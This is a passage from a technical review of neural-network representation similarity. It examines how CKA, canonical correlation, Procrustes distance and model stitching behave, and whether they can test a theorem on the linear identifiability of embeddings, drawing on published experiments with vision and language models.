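None of this justifies using CKA to test linear identifiability. That test needs a score that treats all linearly equivalent models as identical, as Nielsen and colleagues require. Davari and colleagues also see no reason to dismiss linear invariance when the inputs outnumber the dimensions, as they often do in a network's last layers. The layer-matching test mostly concerns hidden layers, to which the theorem does not apply.

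### How dominant directions control the score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated what happens to CKA when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a representation. The cross-covariance loses that component and the two covariance matrices stay the same. If the component is number k, the CKA between the original and the altered version is about

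Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ².

The loss is proportional to the square of the component's variance, so a component with a tenth of the variance of another causes a hundredth of the loss. Cloos and colleagues also used normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which divides the sum of the singular values of C by √(tr S × tr S′). NBS measures how well the best rotation aligns the two representations, and it falls in proportion to the variance itself. Both formulas closely matched the scores they computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

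The table applies the same calculation to two hypothetical models with 768 components each. The variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i, and the models share only the leading components.

| Shared components | NBS | CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.995 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A CKA of 0.94 is thus possible when the models disagree in 758 of 768 dimensions, which together carry 59 percent of the variance.

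Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score against the brain recordings. When they maximized CKA, the adjusted data matched the largest component of the recordings early and the smaller ones only at scores close to 1. On one set of recordings, adjusted data with a CKA near 1 still encoded less about the monkey's task than the recordings did. They found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets.

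Trained classifiers show a similar concentration. In the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that the kernel matrices of two retrained networks were similar on only about ten leading components. They note that this is the number of classes. It is also close to nine, the number of dimensions the theorem constrains in a ten-class model. The match is suggestive but does not show that the shared directions are the ones the theorem constrains.

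### Deleting components from BERT

Another way to judge a score is to damage a representation until the score changes as much as it does between seeds. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, did this with BERT-Base models pretrained from different seeds. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They also trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the representation to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Before any deletion, the probe was 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for chance.

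The tests covered CKA, PWCCA (the weighted version of CCA) and orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the best rotation. The table gives the point at which each distance exceeded the average distance between seeds.

| Score | Components deleted | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

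Deleting 97 percent of the 768 components leaves only about 23. CKA can stay high even then because it weights each component by the square of its variance λᵢ. After the deletion, CKA equals the square root of the remaining share of Σλᵢ². If the variances were proportional to 1/i, the top 23 components would still give a CKA of 0.99.

These thresholds depend on the distance between seeds as well as on the score's sensitivity. By CKA, two seeds differ about as much as a model differs from a copy of itself with 97 percent of the components removed. High CKA between seeds therefore doesn't rule out disagreement in nearly all the low-variance directions. The threshold for PWCCA is lower, but it is still more than half of the components.

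PWCCA failed a different test, in which Ding and colleagues expected corresponding layers of two networks trained from different seeds to be more alike than distant layers of one network. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any layer of its own network. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes distance did so for layers four or five apart.

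Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Each BERT layer adds an update to the previous layer's output, so even distant layers of one model can be close to linearly related. The layers of two seeds have no such connection, and the theorem does not require them to be linearly related below the embedding. PWCCA could be measuring a real difference. Ding and colleagues recognized that their expectations needed refinement, and they then tested whether larger distances accompany larger differences in behavior, such as probe accuracy. Procrustes distance did consistently well on these tests.

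Neither BERT test measures linear identifiability. Even the last layer comes before the extra stage that produces BERT's embedding. Also, a probe can be accurate with only one useful direction, whereas the theorem concerns all directions.

### Bias in small samples

CKA also needs a correction for sample size. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for two unrelated random representations. When both have width m, it reduces to

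CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1).

One experiment compared a random 1,024-dimensional representation of 1,024 inputs with others of increasing width. According to the general formula, the CKA score rises from 0.50 at equal widths to about 0.71 at a width of 250,000, even though the representations are unrelated.

This approximation assumes that all directions have equal variance. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the participation ratio d replaces the width, so the expected score is about d/(n + d) and the inflation is much smaller. The table compares unrelated 768-dimensional models.

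| Inputs | Mean squared canonical correlation | CKA, equal variances | CKA, participation ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.769 | 0.434 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

CKA is therefore less prone to chance agreement than CCA, for the same reason that it is less informative about most of the dimensions.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is positive in both models even if they are unrelated. The standard correction sets both diagonals to zero. With K and K′ as the resulting matrices and **1** as a vector of n ones, an unbiased estimate of the squared norm of the true cross-covariance is

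H(K, K′) = [tr(KK′) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀK′**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKK′**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA is H(K, K′) / √(H(K, K) × H(K′, K′)). It can be slightly negative when two models are unrelated. "Debiased" is more accurate than "unbiased" because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

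Murphy and colleagues checked the correction by comparing image classifiers with human brain recordings. The ordinary score barely changed when they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image. The debiased score was zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly matched ones. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a similar shuffle of 25,000 inputs gave debiased scores of at most 0.00054.

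For large datasets, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes CKA from small batches. It averages each of the three H terms over the batches before taking the ratio, because averaging the ratios would bring back some of the bias.

The correction assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same document are not independent. Two neighboring tokens can have almost the same embedding in both models. Their entry in each kernel matrix then behaves much like a diagonal entry, but the correction doesn't remove it. Spreading the tokens over many documents helps here too.

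### Outliers and shifted groups of inputs

A single input can dominate CKA. Davari and colleagues took two copies of a representation and moved some of the points in one copy a distance c in a fixed direction. Let S₀ be the set of points that stay in place, and let ρ be their share of all the points, with ρ at most one half. As c grows, CKA tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S₀‖² / (average squared length) × √d,

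where d is again the participation ratio. Moving every point except one has the same effect as moving that one point the other way, because centering removes the common shift. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, ρ is 0.0001. If the outlier had an average length before it moved and d is 20, the limit is about 0.0004.

The outlier has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. CKA falls to about 0.71 when c² equals n/√d times the average squared length, here a distance of about 47 typical lengths. Davari and colleagues also needed large distances when they moved one point in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The final layer normalization in GPT-2 and Pythia makes such extreme vectors less likely in the embeddings the theorem covers, but it doesn't prevent smaller shifts of whole groups.

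Shifting a whole group of points has a stronger effect. In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube had not moved relative to one another. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, they moved a whole class in a direction that kept it on the same side of every boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier remained more than 90 percent accurate on both the original and shifted versions.

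The mean canonical correlation, by contrast, barely changes when m is large. Moving points along one direction changes nothing in the m − 1 directions perpendicular to it, so at least m − 1 canonical correlations remain exactly 1. With 768 dimensions, the mean can't fall below 0.998 however far the points move, even though CKA makes the same mismatch look like a complete failure.

Davari and colleagues observe that the shift does not affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. A ten-class model with a 64-dimensional embedding has many such directions, but a model that satisfies the diversity condition has none, because its unembedding differences span the whole space. In that model, shifting the embeddings of some inputs but not others always changes some of the logits, even if the most likely label stays the same. The two copies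 are therefore not linearly equivalent, unless a linear map happens to reproduce the shift.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to reach chosen CKA values while keeping their outputs close to the original ones. They could raise or lower the CKA between a classifier's layers while its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original 85.9 percent. In one such network, the training moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far from the rest. Ordinary training does not target a CKA value, and Davari and colleagues do not claim that the problem is common. But the experiment shows that accuracy constrains CKA only weakly.

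### Evidence that the linear map is close to a rotation

CKA is more useful after other scores have established a linear relation. If held-out canonical correlations are close to 1, some matrix A connects the embeddings. A high CKA is then evidence that A is close to a rotation times a single scale factor, which the theorem does not predict.

CKA can stay fairly high even when the map between two embeddings is not a rotation. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing information from trained networks, proves that mild stretching lowers CKA by at most an amount proportional to the size of the stretch. For small stretches, the decrease is proportional to the square of the stretch, because CKA is a cosine. For whitened embeddings, stretching the directions by random factors with a standard deviation of 10 percent lowers CKA only to about 0.98. Doubling half of the directions and leaving the others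 unchanged still gives a CKA of 0.86.

A dominant direction makes the evidence even weaker. Suppose that f′ has one direction with variance 10,000 and 99 with variance 1, and that A stretches each of the 99 by a factor of 3. CKA is then 0.99997, although A is far from a rotation. A high CKA therefore shows only that A roughly preserves the relative scale and angles of the directions with the most variance.

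Fitting the rotation directly is more informative than computing CKA. The best rotation with one scale factor explains a share NBS² of the variance of f, and the best linear map explains R². If the two are nearly equal on the same inputs, a general linear map explains little more than a rotation does. Nelson and colleagues' rigid and linear maps between two Pythia models allow this kind of comparison. On one of the monkey datasets, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA but not the reverse, so the Procrustes score is also stricter.

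The unembeddings provide a further check. If A = cR for a rotation R, its inverse transpose is R/c, so the rotation fitted to the embeddings should also align the unembedding differences, with the inverse scale factor and no further fitting. If it doesn't, either A stretches some directions used by the unembeddings more than others, or the models are not close to linearly equivalent.

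## Stitching one model's representation into another

Unlike CCA and CKA, model stitching runs part of one network on another network's vectors. A small map, called the stitch, connects the frozen lower layers of one network, the sender, to the frozen upper layers of the other, the receiver. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 to study when two image networks have equivalent representations. Bansal and colleagues score a stitch by the stitching penalty, which is the stitched model's error minus the unmodified receiver's error.

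Most published experiments stitch hidden layers, where the theorem predicts nothing. At the last layer it makes an exact prediction.

### The prediction at the last layer

The sender is all of Model 1 up to its embedding f(x), and the receiver is Model 2's final linear layer. A linear stitch is then a matrix V, and the stitched model gives label y the logit (V f(x))·g′(y). If the models are linearly equivalent, f(x) = A f′(x), where f′(x) is Model 2's embedding. Setting V = A⁻¹ then gives V f(x) = f′(x), so the stitched model assigns exactly Model 2's probabilities on every input.

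We can find this stitch without training anything. Earlier, least squares on the centered unembeddings U and U′ gave A. Swapping the two models in that formula gives the stitch:

V = (U′U′ᵀ)⁻¹ U′Uᵀ.

For linearly equivalent models, V equals A⁻¹. For any other pair, V is the matrix that brings U′ᵀV as close as possible to Uᵀ. The test has four steps:

1. Put the labels of both models in the same order, subtract each model's mean unembedding, and compute V.
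2. Run both models on the same inputs and record f(x) and f′(x).
3. Pass V f(x) through Model 2's final layer and compute the KL divergence from Model 2's own predictions.
4. Measure the squared distance between V f(x) and f′(x) as a share of the variance of f′.

If the final layers have biases b and b′, centered in the same way, the stitch also adds the constant vector (U′U′ᵀ)⁻¹U′(b − b′). The computation is fast even for large models. The slowest step is computing the pseudoinverse of Model 2's unembedding matrix. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) reports that this takes about 10 seconds on one A100 chip for LLaMA 2 models with a 32,000-token vocabulary.

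In the two-dimensional example, suppose again that Model 2 embeds input c at (0, 5) instead of (0, 6). V maps Model 1's embedding of c to (0, 6), where Model 2's final layer gives label 2 a probability of 0.909. The stitched model therefore matches Model 1's prediction for c rather than Model 2's, which is 0.859.

This happens because stitching always projects Model 1's logits onto the patterns that Model 2's final layer can produce. Model 2's own logits are already among these patterns, so the projection never moves Model 1's logits further from them. Two models with a small logit distance therefore always do well in step 3, but step 4 can still reveal errors in directions where Model 2's unembeddings barely differ.

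### Two ways to train a stitch

Published experiments train the stitch instead of computing it from the unembeddings. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two methods.

Task-loss matching adjusts the stitch by gradient descent until the combined model performs the task well. The targets can be the true labels (hard labels) or the receiver's output probabilities (soft labels). Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found the results highly correlated.

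Direct matching trains the stitch, without using the task, to minimize the distance between the stitched representation and the receiver's own representation of the same input. For a linear stitch at the last layer, with squared distance, this is the regression described earlier alongside canonical correlation. The same two scores apply, held-out R² and the KL divergence after the final layer.

At the last layer, soft labels and direct matching have the same perfect solution if Model 2 meets the diversity condition. If a stitch reproduces all of Model 2's probabilities on every input, the centered logits must agree, so U′ᵀ(V f(x) − f′(x)) = 0. Since U′ has rank m, this implies V f(x) = f′(x). When the match is imperfect, soft labels penalize an error by its effect on the probabilities, while direct matching penalizes it by its length.

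Hard labels give no such guarantee, because the stitched model can match or exceed Model 2's accuracy while producing quite different probabilities and embeddings.

### A linear probe in disguise

A linear probe, like the one that Ding and colleagues trained on BERT, shows whether the labels are linearly decodable, meaning that weighted sums of the representation's coordinates can tell them apart. A task-trained stitch at the last layer is a probe of this kind, because

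(V f(x))·g′(y) = f(x)·(Vᵀg′(y)).

The stitched model is thus a linear classifier on f(x) with weight vector Vᵀg′(y) for label y. The only restriction is that the same matrix V must produce every label's weight vector from Model 2's unembeddings, so each row of the weight matrix lies in the span of the rows of Model 2's unembedding matrix.

With few labels, this restriction disappears. If the k − 1 unembedding differences of Model 2 are linearly independent, a suitable V can map them to any k − 1 vectors. The stitch can then reproduce every linear probe, so its best possible accuracy does not depend on Model 2 and would be the same if random vectors replaced Model 2's unembeddings. With many labels, the stitch has far less freedom than a probe, as this table shows.

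| Model | Free numbers in a probe, m(k − 1) | Free numbers in a linear stitch, m² |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 4,608 | 262,144 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2.0 million | 4.2 million |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.51 million | 0.26 million |
| Pythia-160M | about 38 million | 0.59 million |

For the first two models, good accuracy after task-loss matching shows only that the sender's embedding separates the classes. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) illustrated this by replacing the sender with clusters of random noise, one per class, and stitching the noise into an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 just before its final layer. The stitched model reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for the ResNet-50 on real images. They also stitched an ImageNet model into the last layer of a network trained to recognize ten bird species by their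 song. This stitched model classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88 percent accuracy, while the birdsong network was 78 percent accurate on its own task.

Another experiment stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted every label by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch succeeded, especially in the later layers. At the last layer, it only has to map each class to the region that the final layer classifies as the next class. A stitch fitted by direct matching could not do this, because its target for an image of a 7 is the receiver's own representation of that image.

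The restriction matters in a language model because a stitch can reproduce Model 1's logits exactly only if Model 2's final layer can produce the same patterns of logits, which is part of what the theorem predicts for the unembeddings. But a low next-word loss may depend mostly on the directions that separate common words. Direct matching, scored on held-out inputs and the full output distribution, is a closer test of the theorem's prediction.

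### Retrained image classifiers

When the stitch enters a hidden layer, the receiver's remaining layers are nonlinear, so the stitched model is no longer a linear probe. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage for studying early layers, whose representations are useful to later layers but don't yet separate the classes linearly. To stitch convolutional networks together, they applied the same linear map at every image position and trained it with the task loss.

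They tested six architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of several sizes and a vision transformer. Stitching together two networks of the same architecture, trained from different seeds, added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results. An untrained sender added much more error, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task from scratch.

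The training method also mattered little. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNet-50 models that had learned their features without labels into one trained with labels, and the penalty was up to 5 points. For a similar pair on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. They conclude that typical networks trained by gradient descent have essentially equivalent internal representations.

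But they had stitched only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every layer of the first network, the sender, into every layer of the second, the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, however far apart the two were, so a representation from near the end of one network could replace one from near the start of another. The researchers had expected each layer to match one or two counterparts.

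They suggest that late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or that the stitch may produce inputs that look nothing like the receiver's normal representation but still lead to the right label. They call the second possibility hacking. To test for it, they measured how far the task-trained stitch's output was from the receiver's normal representation. It was usually further away than the output of a stitch trained by direct matching, but the gap was too small and irregular to show whether hacking had occurred.

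### Task-loss matching against direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 models and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then checked whether each score could identify matching layers. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network.

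| Score | Same ResNet | Other ResNet | Same ViT | Other ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 8% |

Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time with the 8 ResNet blocks and 8 percent with the 12 transformer blocks. No score reliably matched layers across transformers. The failures of task-loss matching within one network are more striking, because each stitch started from the direct-matching solution. When a layer was stitched to itself, that solution was the identity map, which reproduces the network perfectly, but training on the task moved the stitch away from it.

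Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognize representations unlike those the receiver normally computes there. For most pairs of layers, the detector distinguished a task-trained stitch's output from the normal representation almost perfectly, even though the stitched network classified images well. With direct matching, however, the representations also looked normal if the stitched network was accurate.

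At the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18, a stitched embedding could likewise drift in the 503 directions that do not affect the predictions.

Balogh and Jelasity still consider failed task-loss matching useful evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, because the method is very permissive. At hidden layers, however, matching may fail because training misses a better solution that the stitch could represent. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, used a small nonlinear network to stitch two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and tested them on satellite images. When they placed the stitch after layer 2 of 24 and trained it on the task from a random start, accuracy was 25 percent. When they first trained the same stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features, accuracy reached 52 percent.

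Direct matching has a different weakness in early layers. Mai and colleagues found that stitches with a very small error where the models join could still produce large errors in the receiver's final features, probably because the remaining layers amplify the mismatch.

Neither difficulty arises with a linear stitch at the last layer. The logits are linear in V, so the task loss is convex in V and gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. After the stitch, the only step before the logits is multiplication by U′ᵀ, which can enlarge an error by at most a factor of the largest singular value of U′.

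### Networks that use different information

Stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on entirely different features of an image. Smith and colleagues colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the color. On images whose background color always matched the digit, stitching the color network into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone at all five positions they tried.

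The color network may still have carried some information about shape, so they also trained a sender on plain colored squares and stitched it into a classifier of gray digits, using only the squares to train and test the stitch. Accuracy was 100 percent at every position. They argue that this happens because stitching needs only well-separated clusters. In their random-noise experiment, accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the clusters.

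Direct matching does not fully solve this problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose color indicated the class, then stitched this sender into an ordinary classifier. They compared full output distributions instead of accuracy and found that, at deep layers, the stitched model still agreed closely with the receiver, whether they used hard labels, soft labels or direct matching.

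They propose training the stitch on artificial images. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation of it almost exactly matches that of a real image. The stitch then has to reproduce the receiver's response to the artificial image, but its only input is the sender's representation. If the receiver responds differently to the two images, no stitch can reproduce both responses. They then test the trained stitch on ordinary images. For the sender that relied on the colored pixel, agreement fell to chance.

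This is a sensible but very demanding test of linear identifiability. If f(x) = A f′(x) for every input, two inputs with the same embedding in one model must have the same embedding in the other. But the theorem assumes that the models make equal predictions on the inputs being tested, and training does little to make two networks agree on adjusted noise. Agreement declined faster between networks trained from different seeds than when a network was stitched to itself, which could reflect different behavior on strange inputs more than different representations of normal ones. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to cause errors, agreed more closely on this test.

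Another way to make stitching stricter is to require it to work in both directions. Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that a one-way stitch only has to produce a few representations that trigger the right behavior, and that it can draw on directions that have no effect on the sender's own behavior. Grant's method learns one rotation and scale factor for each model, swaps parts of the rotated representations within and between models, and checks whether behavior changes as expected.

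Stitching between linearly equivalent models should work in both directions, because the stitch from Model 2 to Model 1 is A and the reverse stitch is the inverse of A. A simple check is to fit both stitches separately and see whether their product is close to the identity. If the maps were restricted to rotations, some linearly equivalent models would fail the test.

### The case for judging by function

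Defenders of stitching reply that it measures the right thing, because interchangeability is about function. If the receiver works just as well with another network's representation, any remaining differences are irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues add that a penalty of 3 percentage points has a plain meaning, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network improved. Hernandez and colleagues defend the approach despite their own results, because researchers understand tasks better than they understand the geometry of representations.

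The reply is convincing for engineering. Mai and colleagues used stitching to let two vision models share their early layers in a system that answers questions about images. Running a second full model doubles the resources the vision component needs, but sharing all of that model's layers except the last gave 45 percent of the benefit for about 4 percent more resources. As a control that other studies should copy, they also inserted the same trainable stitch into each model on its own. The combined model still did better, so the gain did not come only from the extra trainable layer.

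The reply is weaker when stitching is used as evidence of what networks have learned. Smith and colleagues found that the color network's representation improved the digit network and, at some layers, the digit network's representation improved the color network. A gain therefore doesn't prove that the sender's representation is better, because then each would be better than the other.

Much of the dispute depends on how narrowly one defines function. If it means accuracy, very different representations can give the same result. If it means the output distribution on every input, and the stitch enters the last layer of a model that meets the diversity condition, then the functions match only when V f(x) equals f′(x), so the functional and geometric criteria agree on which matches are exact. They can still rank imperfect matches differently, for example when two representations differ greatly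 in a direction that barely affects the probabilities.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But stitching can still succeed when alignment is low. For instance, the linearly equivalent pair with a CKA of 0.10 can be stitched perfectly at the last layer.

### Linear stitches between language models

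Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected hidden layers of smaller and larger models from the same family. They used direct matching, with an added penalty that encouraged the maps in the two directions to invert each other. The table gives the average next-token loss on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

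| Sender and receiver | Receiver's own loss | Loss after stitching | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M into Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 2.3 times |
| Pythia-160M into Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-2 medium into GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 1.3 times |
| Gemma-2 2B into Gemma-2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.5 times |
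| Gemma-2 9B into Gemma-2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 1.2 times |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That description fits the GPT-2 pair better than the others, since more than doubling the perplexity makes a model substantially worse. Mapping from the small model to the large one and back made the small model less than 1 percent worse, but a training penalty had pushed the maps toward this result, so it is weak evidence that the two models represent text in the same way. The maps were still useful. A direction that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language often had the same effect in the other after mapping, although this worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

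In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the last-layer experiment that comes closest to the theorem's prediction. They used regularized least squares to fit an affine map from one language model's final embeddings to another's, then passed the mapped embeddings through the second model's frozen final layer. They tested the result on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

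| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B into Llama3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B into Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B into Llama3.2-1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Llama3.2-1B into Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Still, when the stitch works, the stitched model is about as accurate as the sender, even if the receiver alone is much less accurate. One would expect this if the final layer mostly translates an answer that the sender has already computed. This is also a weak test of geometry, because choosing among four letters depends on only three differences between unembeddings. A map could do well here and be wrong in thousands of other directions.

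Free text is a harder test because it uses many more tokens. The best pairs produced coherent answers to instructions. Human raters scored these answers 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for good unstitched models and 1.1 for poor pairs. Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same places.

The theorem needs a shared set of labels, so it does not cover pairs with different vocabularies. There is also a simpler reason for the correlation, which is how Gorbett and Jana paired tokens. They matched each receiver token with the first sender token that ended at the same character or later. When the tokenizers disagree, the sender's token often ends later, so the map is trained on embeddings of different stretches of text.

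They also conclude that models align only in their last one or two layers, because maps between earlier layers had 0 percent accuracy. This inference seems unsafe because, by their description, the mapped vectors from the middle of the network went straight to the receiver's final layer. The receiver's own middle-layer vectors might well fail the same test. Chen and colleagues ran the remaining layers, and their stitched models predicted text reasonably well from hidden layers.

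Neither study compared models that differ only in their seed, and all the pairs in both tables differ in size, training data or both. The predictions within each pair differ too much for the theorem to imply how well a stitch should work. The theorem's guarantee requires equal predictions, although Gorbett and Jana write that it requires matching architectures, objectives and data.

Since A does not depend on the input, a map fitted on one kind of text should also work on another. Another experiment by Gorbett and Jana suggests a way to test this on seed pairs. They fitted maps between text-embedding models on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then gave the mapped embeddings to a classifier trained on the receiver's own. For news topics, accuracy was 71 to 86 percent with the mapped embeddings and 92 to 93 percent with the receiver's. For sorting questions by type, accuracy fell from about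 96 percent to between 58 and 66 percent. Adding 128 of these questions to the text used to fit the map raised it to between 81 and 87 percent. A single linear map therefore describes these pairs only roughly, and a good fit on one kind of text can overstate how well the map works on another.

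## High similarity where the theorem makes no prediction

Two networks with different architectures and different training data can meet the conditions for linear identifiability if their predictions match. But most comparisons across architectures fail several conditions, because the models also differ in width, vocabulary and accuracy.

Researchers often find high similarity where the theorem makes no prediction, including between hidden layers. This similarity is therefore not evidence for the theorem, but it affects how we should interpret the tests on final embeddings. If hidden layers agree about as well as final embeddings do, whatever makes the hidden layers agree may also make the final embeddings agree.

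### A theorem about hidden layers

Nelson and colleagues proved a separate theorem that does cover hidden layers. Let h(x) be one model's hidden representation of input x, and let r be the function that the remaining layers compute, so the output is r(h(x)). The second model has h′ and r′, with the same number of hidden dimensions. The theorem assumes that training determines the output completely, so that r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)) for every input. Then there are a rotation or reflection R and a shift b such that, for almost every input,

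‖h′(x) − (R h(x) + b)‖ ≤ c √(2L + L²) Δ.

The three constants are:

- **L** bounds how much the remaining layers distort small distances. If two nearby hidden vectors are a distance t apart, their outputs must be between t/(1 + L) and (1 + L)t apart. (This L is a number, unrelated to the matrix L in the earlier proof.)
- **Δ** is the diameter of the hidden representation, the largest distance between any two hidden vectors.
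- **c** depends only on the number of hidden dimensions. It is about 18.8 for three dimensions and never decreases as the number grows.

The functions r and r′ must also be smooth and one-to-one, and the set of hidden vectors must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The proof combines the two models into one map. Since r′ is one-to-one, it has an inverse, and h′(x) = T(h(x)), where T applies r and then the inverse of r′. Both maps stretch small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T stretches them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Convexity extends this bound to all pairs of points, because the lengths of short segments along the line between two points add up. No distance exceeds Δ, so T changes every distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ. A theorem in geometry then implies that a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid map,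 which preserves them exactly.

The bound is useful only when L is tiny. In three dimensions, it reaches the full diameter Δ at an L of 0.0014. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter, L must be below 0.000014. Nelson and colleagues measured average errors of 0.10 to 0.11 between masked autoencoders after the best rigid map. These errors are much smaller than the theorem can guarantee at any realistic distortion.

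### Varying the distortion on MNIST

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted trend with small autoencoders that compress MNIST digits to two numbers. All linear layers were orthogonal, so only the activation function could distort distances. They used LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant α, the leak. The decoder applies it three times, so 1 + L is at most 1/α³. With α = 1, the network is linear and L is 0.

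They trained pairs of autoencoders at six leak values from 0 to 1, with ten repetitions each, and discarded 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction. For the rest, they estimated the decoder's distortion at 1,000 points and measured the average error that remained after the best rigid map. The error fell toward zero as L did. Another 175 runs on single digits gave a similar pattern.

The trend agrees with the theorem but does not test the bound. The main analysis used the average distortion instead of the maximum that the theorem requires, although the maximum gave a similar curve. The fitted curve, a√(L + L²) + b, also has a free scale and offset. The architecture's limit on L is too loose for a useful guarantee. At α = 0.9, L could be as high as 0.37, which makes the theorem's bound more than twice the diameter.

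Changing the leak α changes how close the networks are to linear, as well as changing L. At α = 1, the best autoencoder of this kind projects each image onto the two leading principal components of the data, so two well-trained runs must agree up to a rotation or reflection. Values of α just below 1 may give similar representations because the networks are still almost linear.

### Why L is hard to measure in a large model

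L is a worst case over every hidden vector and every direction, so it depends on the largest and smallest singular values of the Jacobian of r, the matrix of its derivatives. Nelson and colleagues tried ten random directions at each point, which is enough in two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, ten random directions would almost certainly miss the extremes. For example, if 767 singular values equal 1 and the last equals 0.01, r typically changes the length of a small step in a random direction by less than 0.1 percent. The estimate of L would then be near 0, although the true value is 99.

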